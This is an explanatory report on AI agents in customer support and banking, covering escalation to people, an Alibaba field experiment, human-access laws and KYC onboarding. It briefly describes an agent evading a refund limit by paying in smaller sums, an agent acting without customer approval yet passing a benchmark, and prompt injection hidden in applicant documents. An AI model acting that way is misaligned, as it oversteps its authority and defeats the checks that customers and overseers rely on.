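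The grading has weaknesses too. An agent that processes a return without asking for the customer's approval can still pass τ-bench, because the database ends up in the right state. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a benchmark page from Princeton University, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra included corrections to the older tests in τ³-bench, so scores from different versions are hard to compare.

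### Containment, resolution and repeat contacts

Companies that use AI support agents usually report three rates. The containment rate is the share of support cases that never reach a human worker, whether or not the problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share of cases in which the problem was solved. The repeat-contact rate is the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set time, often seven days.

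Suppose 1,000 customers each start a chat, and 700 of them never reach a person. Of those 700, 150 come back within a week with the same problem and 100 give up. The agent helped the other 450. The containment rate is 70%, but the agent's resolution rate is 45%. Among the customers who dealt only with the agent, the repeat-contact rate is 150 out of 700, or about 21%.

The repeat-contact rate does not count the 100 customers who gave up, because they never contact the company again. To find them, the company has to survey its customers or have people read a sample of closed cases.

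Containment can even rise because the agent fails. If the 150 customers return and the agent sends them away again without help, 850 of the 1,150 chats will never have reached a person. Containment is now 74%, although the agent hasn't helped anyone else. Clark describes a similar pattern at companies that automate too much, where containment looks good but fewer customers get a solution at the first contact and staff spend longer on the cases that reach them.

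Some of the industry is changing what it measures. Veiga (2026), in *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI*, reports that support teams now care less about keeping calls short and customers away from staff, and more about solving the problem. But companies also need to define "resolved". In the example, a company would report 70% if it counted every contained chat as resolved, and 55% if it excluded chats where the customer came back.

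This matters for judging the figures that companies publish. Vagaro, a booking platform for salons and spas, reports that it resolves 44% of incoming requests automatically with AI features from the software company Zendesk, and that its customer satisfaction score is around 92%. The 44% is a share of all incoming requests, so it is more informative than a share of only the chats that the agent took on. But Clark, who cites the figures, doesn't give the number of requests or define "resolved", and both Vagaro and Zendesk benefit from a high number. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that can handle about 47% of customer enquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. An enquiry that a chatbot has handled may still be unsolved, so this figure could be closer to a containment rate.

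### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that offers "buy now, pay later" loans, is a well-known example of replacing support work with AI. In 2024 it said its assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, handled two-thirds of its customer service chats and did the work of about 700 full-time staff. It also reported fewer repeat contacts and expected the assistant to add about $40 million to its annual profit.

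In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the quality of its service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again for remote support work so that customers could always speak to a person. It started with a pilot of only two workers, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report on the interview. Clark recounts that the Associated Press found Klarna also brought people back for sensitive cases such as identity theft, which the assistant could not handle reliably.

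Klarna kept the assistant, however, and gave it more to do. Siemiatkowski said that by November 2025 it did the work of more than 850 full-time staff and had saved $60 million (Observer, *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report*, 2025). These are the company's own estimates, and its chief executive had investors to persuade. The staff figure also measures how much work the assistant takes on, so it could be high even if many customers had to contact the company again.

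Klarna's admission about quality is more convincing because it went against the company's earlier publicity. It suggests that savings and chat volume were poor measures of how well the assistant served customers. It doesn't show that the assistant was bad at routine requests, which Klarna still gives it.

Klarna's AI assistant takes routine requests, and the company has resumed hiring support staff for complex ones, IBTimes UK reported in July 2026. The hiring hasn't reversed the decline in Klarna's total workforce, which fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, mainly because Klarna won't replace people who leave, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. In November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for another assistant, which handles purchases, returns and bookings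 for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* describes it as live with a small group of early users.

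## When a support agent hands over to a person

A company that uses both an agent and support staff, as Klarna does, needs rules for moving cases between them. It also has to decide what information goes with each case, because the person who takes over often hasn't seen any of the conversation. The handoff is the transfer of the case together with that information.

An agent can mention human colleagues without escalating the case. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a way of turning written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply as an escalation if it connects the customer to a live person, opens a ticket for a specialist, or promises that someone will get in touch. A reply that only gives a phone number doesn't count. This distinction is sensible, since a customer who has to call and start again has gained little from the agent. An agent fails the checks if it keeps a case that a person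 should handle or escalates one it should handle itself.

### What triggers an escalation

A support case usually moves to a person for one of six reasons.

| Trigger | Example | Who or what notices | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | "Can I talk to someone?" | The agent, or a button | The agent offers more help instead |
| Missing ability | The customer's question changes to one the agent has no tool for | The agent or a monitoring program | The agent guesses |
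| A policy limit | A £400 refund when the agent may pay £100 | The refund tool | The agent pays in several smaller sums |
| High stakes | The customer reports identity theft | The agent or a monitoring program | The agent treats it as a forgotten password |
| Signs of anger | The customer complains for the third time | A monitoring program | The alert comes too late |
| A supervisor's judgement | The agent has misunderstood the problem | A person watching the chat | The supervisor is busy elsewhere |

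Software can act on a customer's request for a person, or on the policy limit, with little judgement. A button can start the transfer, and the refund tool can reject any total above £100. The other triggers are harder to apply because they depend on interpreting the conversation.

The agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) tracks clarifying questions and requests for a person over the whole conversation, rather than escalating on a single keyword, and starts again when the customer changes the subject. Signals from the conversation can trigger a proposed handoff, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. This avoids a needless transfer when a customer only mentions having spoken to someone yesterday. But if the rules require several requests, a customer who clearly wants a person has to keep asking.

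NatWest, a British bank, has built an agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that looks for customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable, and directs them elsewhere, for instance to a specialist team's phone line. Its precision and recall were both above 90%. If 100 customers needed a handoff, a model with 90% precision and recall would catch 90 of them, miss ten, and send ten other customers to staff unnecessarily. However, the tests relied on set trigger phrases, which a frightened customer may not use.

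Anger is harder to recognise. The bank's researchers also compared an AI judge's ratings of conversations with those of human experts. The two agreed in 79% to 92% of cases on matters such as factual accuracy, but in only about 60% on empathy and whether the conversation was likely to frustrate a customer. Random yes-or-no answers would agree 50% of the time.

### Why the agent's own doubts are not enough

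An agent could also escalate whenever it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out how sure it should be before it acts. Suppose a person's time costs *c*ₗ per case, a wrong action costs *c*ᵥ, and the agent is right with probability *p*. Acting then costs (1 − *p*) × *c*ᵥ on average, while escalating always costs *c*ₗ. The agent should therefore escalate if

*p* < 1 − *c*ₗ / *c*ᵥ

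If a worker's time costs £4 and a wrong refund costs £40, the agent should act only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If the mistake would cost £400, the threshold rises to 99%.

The rule works only if the agent can judge its own accuracy and applies the right threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a hotel guest would cancel. In one test, they told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked them to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the likely accuracy passed 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, did so only above 91%. Without this information, the models behaved as if they were right 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, but their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%.

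When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained a small Qwen model to do the calculation explicitly, and it chose correctly almost every time. But a support agent rarely has a reliable accuracy figure for the case it is handling, and without one the Qwen model chose correctly only about 84% of the time, because it made up its own.

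The models tested were mostly small, none was answering customers, and newer ones may be better at judging themselves. But neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold, so a company that switches models has to measure it again. The safer design keeps the spending limit, the button for reaching a person and the monitoring program outside the agent, so they still work when the agent is confidently wrong.

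### What should travel with the case

A refund dispute on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, illustrates a poor handoff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Alibaba's support staff, describes the case. The customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598, and sent a screenshot. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker took over and asked whether the order number was correct, and the customer had to state the price again. The worker then found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid back the rest.

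The worker could have started with that fee if five things had come with the case.

| What travels | In this case | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The full chat, with the screenshot | The customer has to repeat the story |
| Account facts | The order number, 653 paid, 598 refunded | The worker has to look up the order |
| Actions taken | The agent checked the refund but paid nothing more | The worker pays twice, or repeats a failed step |
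| Reason for transfer | The customer disputes the agent's answer | The worker gives the same answer again |
| Open question | Why is 55 missing? | The worker has to read everything before starting |

The agent can draft the open question, but the account facts should come directly from the company's records and the list of actions from the log of tool calls. An agent that has misunderstood a case will probably summarise it wrongly. In this example it might have written "refund complete, customer confused". The agent must also stop acting once the worker takes over, or both may issue the same refund.

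Companies that sell support software are building handovers to a person into their products. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, a worker who takes over from Salesforce's agent opens the same console that the agent used, and Genesys's software can pass on the full history. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. That is fair to the buyer, but it also gives Zendesk a reason to prefer agents that don't hand over their cases.

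### The Alibaba experiment

Wang and colleagues' study is unusually informative because Alibaba chose at random which workers would supervise an agent. The 647 participants were remote gig workers whom Alibaba paid per chat, with a bonus for quality. For the first two weeks of August 2024, they all handled their chats themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised an agent on some chats, while the other 345 kept handling all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, apparently including those from the first two weeks.

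The agent could take only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Its supervisors handled everything else, typically with about three chats open at once. One monitoring program checked for signs of frustration, and another for requests that had moved beyond the agent's abilities. Either could pass the chat to the supervisor, who could also step in unprompted. Once the supervisor took over, they had to finish the case.

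To measure the agent's effect, Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed after the launch. On chats open to the agent, average duration fell by 16.8% and ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The seven-day repeat-contact rate rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but when the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points.

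Chats left to people improved slightly. Their ratings rose by 0.091 points and they became 1.8% shorter. Workers with an agent switched away from these chats less often, so they seem to have used some of the time saved to concentrate on them. Across all chats, the agent made service about 3% faster without a significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. However, customers rated only 17% of chats.

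Wang and colleagues then grouped the agent's chats by how they ended and compared each group with similar chats that people had handled from start to finish.

| Outcome | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation by the monitor | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation by the monitor | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
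| Escalation by the supervisor | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.858 |

(The paper gives the changes in duration on a logarithmic scale and reads them directly as percentages, which is close enough for small changes but not for large ones. The table converts them exactly, so the paper's 64.6% fall becomes 48%. On the same basis, the overall fall of 16.8% is about 15.5%.)

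People had to finish almost two-thirds of the agent's chats. This worked when the problem was technical. The customer waited longer but rated the service about as highly as when a person handled the whole chat. When the monitor detected anger, the chat took 50% longer, the customer was more likely to come back, and the rating dropped by almost a point.

But emotional escalations were too rare to explain most of the overall fall in ratings. Multiplying each group's change by its share of chats gives an average fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 measured in the experiment. Chats that nobody escalated account for about 0.30 points of this fall, and emotional escalations for only 0.08. A company that improved only how its staff handle escalated chats would therefore not address most of the dissatisfaction.

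Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the way the agent communicated, since customers who never reached a person were no more likely to contact support again than those served by a person. That fits the data, but some customers may not have returned because they had given up on both the problem and the company.

### Why late rescues went badly

After an emotional escalation, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. In transcripts rated by an AI model, they also asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and took the initiative less often, but showed about as much empathy as in other cases. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of human assistants.

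Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after concluding that one's actions make no difference. Their co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around, so they put in less effort.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure what workers believed. Workers were paid per chat, which may also have discouraged them from spending longer on difficult ones. A worker who takes over late may also have fewer questions to ask because the customer has already answered some. The paper treats the workers' smaller share of the conversation as a sign of low effort, but that share automatically falls the longer the agent talks before the handover.

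Timing seems to matter more than who starts the escalation. The monitor tended to flag anger late in a chat, when the customer was already very dissatisfied. Supervisors stepped in earlier, and the monitor also flagged technical problems earlier. Workers put in similar effort in both of these early takeovers. Ratings still fell by about half a point when supervisors stepped in, but these customers may have been less likely to contact support again.

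The random assignment of workers supports the overall results but not this comparison, because the study didn't randomize which customers became angry or when a worker stepped in. Wang and colleagues instead paired 11,069 of the agent's chats with chats from workers who had no agent, matching them on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was.

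The chats in each pair are alike only at the start. Suppose a customer calmly asks the agent about a missing refund, learns that the shop doesn't owe one, and gets angry. The monitor flags the chat as an emotional escalation. It is paired with a chat that began just as calmly with a human worker, but that customer may well have been owed the money and left happy. Part of the gap between their ratings then comes from the bad news, which a person would have had to deliver too. The fall of 0.928 points therefore probably overstates the damage from the agent and the late handover.

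For chats without an escalation, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. The monitor and the supervisors had already removed many of the chats that were going wrong, so those that remained should have been easier than the chats they were paired with. Ratings for the remaining chats still fell by 0.858 points, so the agent's real effect on these customers may have been even worse.

A company could test how much timing matters by having the monitor alert a worker at the first sign of irritation in a random half of chats, and at the usual point in the rest. If early alerts led to better ratings and fewer repeat contacts, the company could work out whether the improvement justified the extra interruptions.

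The agent dates from 2024. Agents have since improved greatly on simulated support tasks, so a current one would probably need fewer technical rescues and might communicate better. Companies shouldn't use the 65% escalation rate or the exact fall in ratings to predict how a new product will perform. The difficulty of late rescues is more likely to persist, because it depends on customers, staff and how soon someone notices that a customer is angry. A better agent may even make the remaining work harder for staff, since the cases that still reach them will include fewer easy ones.

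### Who should supervise the agent

A company can have specialists supervise its AI agent or add that work to the duties of ordinary support staff. Specialists would watch the agent's chats and take over when necessary, while their colleagues handled everything else. They might notice a customer's anger sooner and respond faster because they would have no cases of their own. But Wang and colleagues warn that specialists could gradually lose touch with the problems customers bring, and that a constant stream of frustrated customers could exhaust them. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for such staff.

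Alibaba used mixed roles, in which the same people supervised the agent and handled other chats from start to finish. This keeps their skills in use and probably explains why ratings improved on the chats left to people. But a worker who is busy with another chat may not notice that the agent needs help. Alibaba didn't test specialists who only supervise, so the idea that they would be faster is still a guess.

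The benefit of mixed roles also depends on how much work the agent takes. At Taobao, a gain of 0.091 points on 94% of chats outweighed a loss of 0.412 points on the other 6%. If both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would fall below their level without the agent once it took more than about 18% of chats. At 50%, they would be 0.16 points below that level. The effects might well change as the agent's share grew, but a successful trial on a small share of chats is weak evidence that a much larger rollout would also succeed.

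A company could also rotate staff between the two jobs. This would spread the strain and keep everyone in practice, while always leaving someone free to watch the agent.

### The right to reach a person

Customers want to be able to reach a person even if they like the agent. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. Half said that companies' use of generative AI made their interactions easier, but 87% said it was essential for companies that use it to offer access to a person. Customers who were unwilling to use AI for support most often named the ability to switch to a person as something that might change their minds.

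People can call an option essential in a survey without ever using it, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how many customers would use this one. Still, the finding suggests that customers may be more willing to try the agent if they can easily switch to a person. Gartner advises companies not to make AI a mandatory first step for every issue, because customers who reach a person only after several failed attempts are less likely to use the tool again.

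Some lawmakers now require such an exit, and others have proposed one.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | When a customer can get a person |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | In force; companies must comply by late December 2026 | On request at any point, with 95% of requests answered within three minutes on average |
| California | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | On request during business hours, within 15 minutes or by appointment |
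| New York City | Proposed on 20 October 2026 | Through a single button or command |
| European Union | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | When a problem arises in an ongoing contract and other means don't work |

Spain's Law 10/2025 is the strictest of these. It forbids companies to use answering machines or similar systems as the only form of customer service (BOE, 2025). A customer dealing with a bot must be able to ask for a person from the main menu and at any moment. That person has to answer in real time and identify themselves. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor, who must take over within three minutes or call back on the same working day. The company may not hang up on a customer because the wait is too long, and it bears the burden of proving that it complied.

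The law covers providers of essential services, such as water, energy and transport, as well as companies with at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Sector rules take precedence for banks and telecoms companies. A telecoms company has to provide a person only as a last resort, and its customers have no right to speak to a supervisor. The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gave companies 12 months to adapt, according to El Cronista's *Por disposición de la Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención*.

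Companies can still use bots to sort calls and settle simple matters, according to Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026), though some coverage has described the law as a ban on them. An AI agent that picks up immediately, lets callers explain the problem and lets them ask for a person seems to satisfy the law's separate requirement to answer 95% of calls within three minutes. The stricter time limit starts when the caller asks for a person.

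Companies object to the cost of having to answer calls in under three minutes. Telecinco's *Atender llamadas en menos de tres minutos y prohibir contestadores automáticos* (2026) quotes the industry association DigitalES, which compares the requirement to the standard for emergency calls and says thousands of companies would need oversized contact centres.

The objection is strongest for small teams. Suppose 30 customers an hour ask for a person, at random moments, and each conversation averages six minutes, which is enough work to keep three people busy. By Erlang C, the standard formula for call-centre queues, four workers would answer about 69% of requests within three minutes, five would answer 91%, and six would answer 98%. The company therefore needs six people, twice as many as the work requires. With 300 requests an hour, enough to occupy 30 people, it needs only 35. Large centres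 need proportionally less spare capacity because busy and quiet moments even out, and the law applies mostly to large companies. Staff who handle other work between requests would reduce the cost further.

California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, sets a looser standard for companies with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) explains that these companies must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day. They must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The law exempts credit reporting agencies, and hospitals when they provide patient care.

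Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609 directly. A company may have to pay up to $5,000 for its first violation and up to $10,000 for any later one. Customers may still be able to sue under the state's unfair competition law, according to National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, PYMNTS reports, partly because it expected a fixed time limit to make workers rush one customer to reach the next. That is a real risk, especially if a company pays per chat, as Alibaba did. New York City's proposed rule would also require companies to keep records of every automated interaction for three years, which could help show whether customers' requests for a person had any effect.

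The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would give consumers the right to communicate with a human in customer service, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the right applies to problems in an ongoing contract, and only when other means are not effective. Under a related reform of consumer protection rules, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their global turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

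According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, which would apply directly in every member state 12 months after it enters into force. They will need to settle who decides whether other means have failed. If a company can insist on several attempts with its agent first, many customers will reach a person only once they are angry, which is when Taobao's workers were least successful.

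## Agents inside banks and investment firms

Banks and investment firms also use agents for work that customers never see. Customers often notice when a support agent makes a mistake, but a mistake in this internal work goes into a file or a set of accounts that colleagues then rely on.

When a company applies for an account, an agent can read its documents and work out who owns the company. If a monitoring program flags a payment as possible fraud or money laundering, an agent can collect the account's history and recommend closing the alert or sending it to an investigator. In reconciliation, an agent compares the bank's ledger with statements from other banks and confirmations from trading partners, and looks for amounts that don't match. Other agents analyse companies' financial statements for investment staff or draft internal reports.

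Some of these mistakes are much easier to catch than others. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, points out that ordinary software can compare a settlement amount that an agent has extracted with the entry in the ledger. But if an agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, nobody may look at the flagged payment again.

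Marco Argenti, chief information officer of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, told American Banker that good rules-based systems handle most of this work but leave people with the exceptions, such as an identity document that is about to expire. If 1% of 100 million daily transactions don't fit the rules, a bank has a million exceptions a day. Goldman keeps its rules-based systems and adds agents to handle the exceptions.

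### Onboarding a company

Before a bank accepts a company as a client, it has to find out who owns the company and whether dealing with those people is legal and safe. This is part of "know your customer" (KYC). Banks often assign 10% to 15% of their staff to KYC and money-laundering checks, according to an October 2026 report by the consultancy McKinsey, described in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*.

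Suppose a food wholesaler, Northgate Foods, applies for an account at a bank that checks everyone who owns at least 25% of a client. The agent collects the company's registration papers and its share register, which lists Anna Keller with 45%, her husband Tom with 15% and a company called Larch Holdings with 40%. To find the people behind Larch Holdings, the agent has to request a second register. It shows that Daniel Marsh owns 70% of Larch, so his indirect share of Northgate is:

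0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, or 28%

The bank therefore has to check Marsh, even though his name isn't in Northgate's own documents. It may also have to check Tom Keller, despite his smaller share. Argenti says Goldman's agents have to notice when an owner's spouse is also an owner, because the spouse then needs a separate check.

If the agent stops at the first register, it misses Marsh, and every later step uses the incomplete list. The agent finds no match for the listed names on sanctions lists, so the file correctly shows that every listed owner passed. A misread document can have the same effect. If the agent reads Marsh's 70% as 10% on a poor scan, his calculated share of Northgate falls to 4% and he drops off the list. Software that checks whether the shares in each register add up to 100% would catch the misread figure, but not the register the agent never requested.

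Screening can also go wrong when the list is complete. Many people are called Daniel Marsh, so the agent has to decide whether a news story about a fraud conviction refers to the one being screened. McKinsey found AI weaker at this kind of judgement than at tasks it can check against data, according to CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese summary of the same report. If the agent misreads Marsh's year of birth, it may dismiss a true match and give a plausible reason for doing so.

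The agent then proposes a risk rating, drafts the file and sends it to an employee, who decides whether to accept the client. An employee who reads only the draft sees a low rating and no concerns about the owners. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, told American Banker that Claude's outputs link each conclusion to its source. These links make it easier to catch a misread document, but they don't reveal a missing one. A safer file would include an ownership chart and mark as unfinished any branch that ends in a company instead of a person. The employee would then see that nobody had checked who owns Larch Holdings.

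One bank in McKinsey's report ran ten evaluations of AI across its onboarding process, and set minimums of 80% for accuracy and 70% for consistency between repeated runs. Consistency ranged from 72% to 100%, so all ten met that minimum, although in the weakest about one run in four gave a different answer to the same input.

Minimums like these are low for a process with several steps. If each of five independent steps were right 80% of the time, only about a third of files would be free of errors. An agent can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by missing Marsh on every run.

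### Maker and checker

Banks have long divided sensitive work between a maker, who prepares a payment or a client file, and a checker, who approves it. This protects the bank from honest mistakes, because the checker may notice what the maker overlooked. It also makes fraud harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

A bank can keep this rule when an agent becomes the maker, but the checker's job changes. A colleague who felt uneasy about Larch Holdings could have mentioned it, and an experienced checker knows which colleagues' files need a closer look. An agent's drafts read equally well whether they are right or wrong. A tired clerk makes scattered mistakes, but an agent that misunderstands one type of holding company may get every client with that structure wrong. The applicant supplies many of the documents, and a dishonest one could hide text in them that the agent mistakes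 for an instruction. This attack is known as prompt injection.

The checker also has less time for each file. Argenti expects the same group of people to handle five to ten times as many cases with agents. An analyst who used to complete four files in an eight-hour day had two hours for each. With five to ten times as many files, the analyst would have 12 to 24 minutes for each.

McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* claims that one person can typically supervise 20 or more agents, and that productivity can rise by 200% to 2,000%. But according to CafeF, productivity in McKinsey's projects has so far only about doubled, a rise of 100%, with quality at least as good as before. Those results come mainly from European banks in 2025 and 2026. The lower figure is more believable, although McKinsey earns money from such projects and has reason to present them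 well.

Human checking is expensive enough that banks will want to cut it. McKinsey estimates that for a customer-service task in banking, human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent, and the AI model 20% to 25%. It suggests checking only a sample of outputs, but warns that in regulated work this is a decision about risk as well as cost. Sampling is reasonable for reconciliation if software checks the remaining amounts. It is much riskier for onboarding, where missing a single owner could lead the bank to do business with someone under sanctions.

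A bank might instead have a second agent check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

errors that get through = maker's errors × share of those errors that the checker misses

Suppose the first agent misses an owner in 40 of 1,000 files. A checker who overlooks one in ten of these errors leaves four faulty files. A second copy of the same model, with the same documents and instructions, might leave 30, each approved twice, because whatever made the first copy stop at Northgate's register will probably make the second stop there too.

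A second copy of the agent catches some random errors. If an agent gives a different answer one time in four, running it again will often reveal a disagreement that a person can settle. Bandyopadhyay recommends having the model cross-check its own output as one of several safeguards, and this is cheap enough to be worthwhile. But a good checker needs information or methods that the first agent didn't have. Software could compare the agent's list of owners with an official company register, or a different model could extract the owners without seeing the first list. Different models can still share a weakness, so the bank should test the pair on files with known errors.

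### What large banks let their agents do

By February 2026, Goldman had worked with Anthropic's engineers for six months on agents for trade accounting, client checks and onboarding. *Goldman Sachs, Anthropic Team Up to Automate Banking* (2026), a Reuters story on Newsmax, reports that the bank confirmed this but was still at an early stage and gave no launch date. American Banker reports that the agents read documents, extract names and decide whether to ask for another document. Goldman keeps a human in the loop. Argenti's estimate of five to ten times as many cases is a forecast, not a measured result.

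At UBS, a Swiss bank, agents search meeting notes, accounts and emails, and send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day, for instance when a client's annuity is about to mature. After an adviser approves a transaction, the agents can carry out the trade or transfer the money, according to Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. Advisers are in a good position to catch an unsuitable trade because they know the client, but they may be less likely to notice when an agent fails to send an alert.

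BNY, an American bank, gives each of its "digital employees" a login, daily tasks and a human manager who checks the quality of its work. The separate login lets the bank restrict what each agent opens and trace what it did. Calling the manager's check a "performance review" could be misleading, because an agent's behaviour can change overnight when its developer updates the model. A year of good work is therefore weaker evidence about next month for an agent than for a person.

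JPMorgan has more than 500 AI uses, according to Observer's *Goldman Sachs’ Information Chief Marco Argenti Deepens A.I. Push with Anthropic* (2026), but that count includes more than agents. In July 2026, JPMorgan researchers described eight agents that classify the state of the market and shift money between investments accordingly. Almazora reports that in tests on about 20 years of past data, all eight beat a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk. The best earned an extra 0.7 percentage points a year.

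These tests are weak evidence that the agents would make money in future. The agents run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose training data includes accounts of the 2008 crash and the recovery that followed. An agent could do well on old data by using its knowledge of what happened next. The best of eight results will also look better than a typical one, partly by luck.

The FSB draft describes banks as quick to use AI in operations and risk management but cautious about using it for core financial decisions in front-office work. Morgan Stanley, for example, told Reuters that its agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

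### How many firms use agents

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a survey published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, found that 52% of financial firms were active with agents. Another 2026 survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance*, found that 62% had deployed them.

| | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Cloud Security Alliance |
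|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 352 financial firms, 203 of them fintechs | 340 IT and security professionals |
| When | October 2025 to January 2026 | 15 January to 1 March 2026 |
| What counts as an agent | A system that pursues a goal through several autonomous steps | Anything from a simple task bot to a largely independent system |
| What counts as use | A pilot or anything beyond it | Deployment |
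| Result | 52% | 62% |

The gap is larger than ten points if pilots don't count. Of the Cambridge respondents, 29% were piloting agents and only 23% had gone further, so the closer comparison is 23% with 62%. A survey by the chipmaker Nvidia, which the Cambridge report cites, found that 21% of financial institutions had agents in production.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the surveys define an agent. Cognetryx, a software vendor, notes on its blog that the Cloud Security Alliance's survey counted simple task bots as agents. A bank whose only "agent" is a bot that resets passwords could answer yes to that survey and no to the Cambridge one. Customer service was the most common use, at 63%, so the headline figure is a poor measure of agent use in onboarding or accounting. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 93% of the firms that had deployed agents gave them some autonomy, but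 not all of these agents necessarily work unsupervised.

The samples differ too. Security staff may know about agents that senior managers don't, but 11% of the security staff surveyed didn't know whether their firm ran any. If several respondents worked for the same large bank, the survey counted that bank more than once. Anjuna, which sells security software for AI, commissioned the research and benefits if agents seem to be spreading faster than firms can control them.

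The Cambridge survey has its own bias, because firms chose whether to take part and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so. More than a third of participating firms had fewer than 50 employees. Fintechs (young, technology-based financial firms) were ahead of traditional institutions in adopting agents, by 57% to 45%, but their lead was mostly in pilots. About 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions had moved beyond pilots. The best estimate for early 2026 is that a fifth to a quarter of firms regularly used agents that carry out several steps, and the share is probably higher now.

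### How well agents analyse companies

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests agents on the work of junior financial analysts. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, worked with finance experts to write 927 questions about public companies. An agent has two hours per question and six tools, including a search of official company filings, a calculator and a record of share prices. Three AI models grade each answer against a list of points it should include. An answer that misses any essential point scores zero.

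Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash led in June 2026 with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. These scores include partial credit, and the best models earned full credit on only about 46% of the questions. Developers have released stronger models since then, so current agents would probably do better.

Scores varied widely by task. The best scores were above 70% for summarizing filings, calculating figures such as revenue growth and comparing results with forecasts. They were between 45% and 50% for adjusting figures from several documents to make companies comparable. No agent scored above 23% on building financial models or on comparing the prices paid in past takeovers.

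Financial models are difficult because each result feeds into the next calculation. A simple way to value a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate is:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a cash flow of £10 million, growth of 2% and a discount rate of 8%, the company is worth about £167 million. If the agent uses a discount rate of 9% instead, the value falls to £143 million. The arithmetic may be correct and the result still looks reasonable, but a buyer who relied on it would bid £24 million too little. In one of Vals AI's examples, a small model took 34 turns to build such a valuation and came close to the expected figures, but failed most of the checks. A larger model took 12 turns and passed most of the checks.

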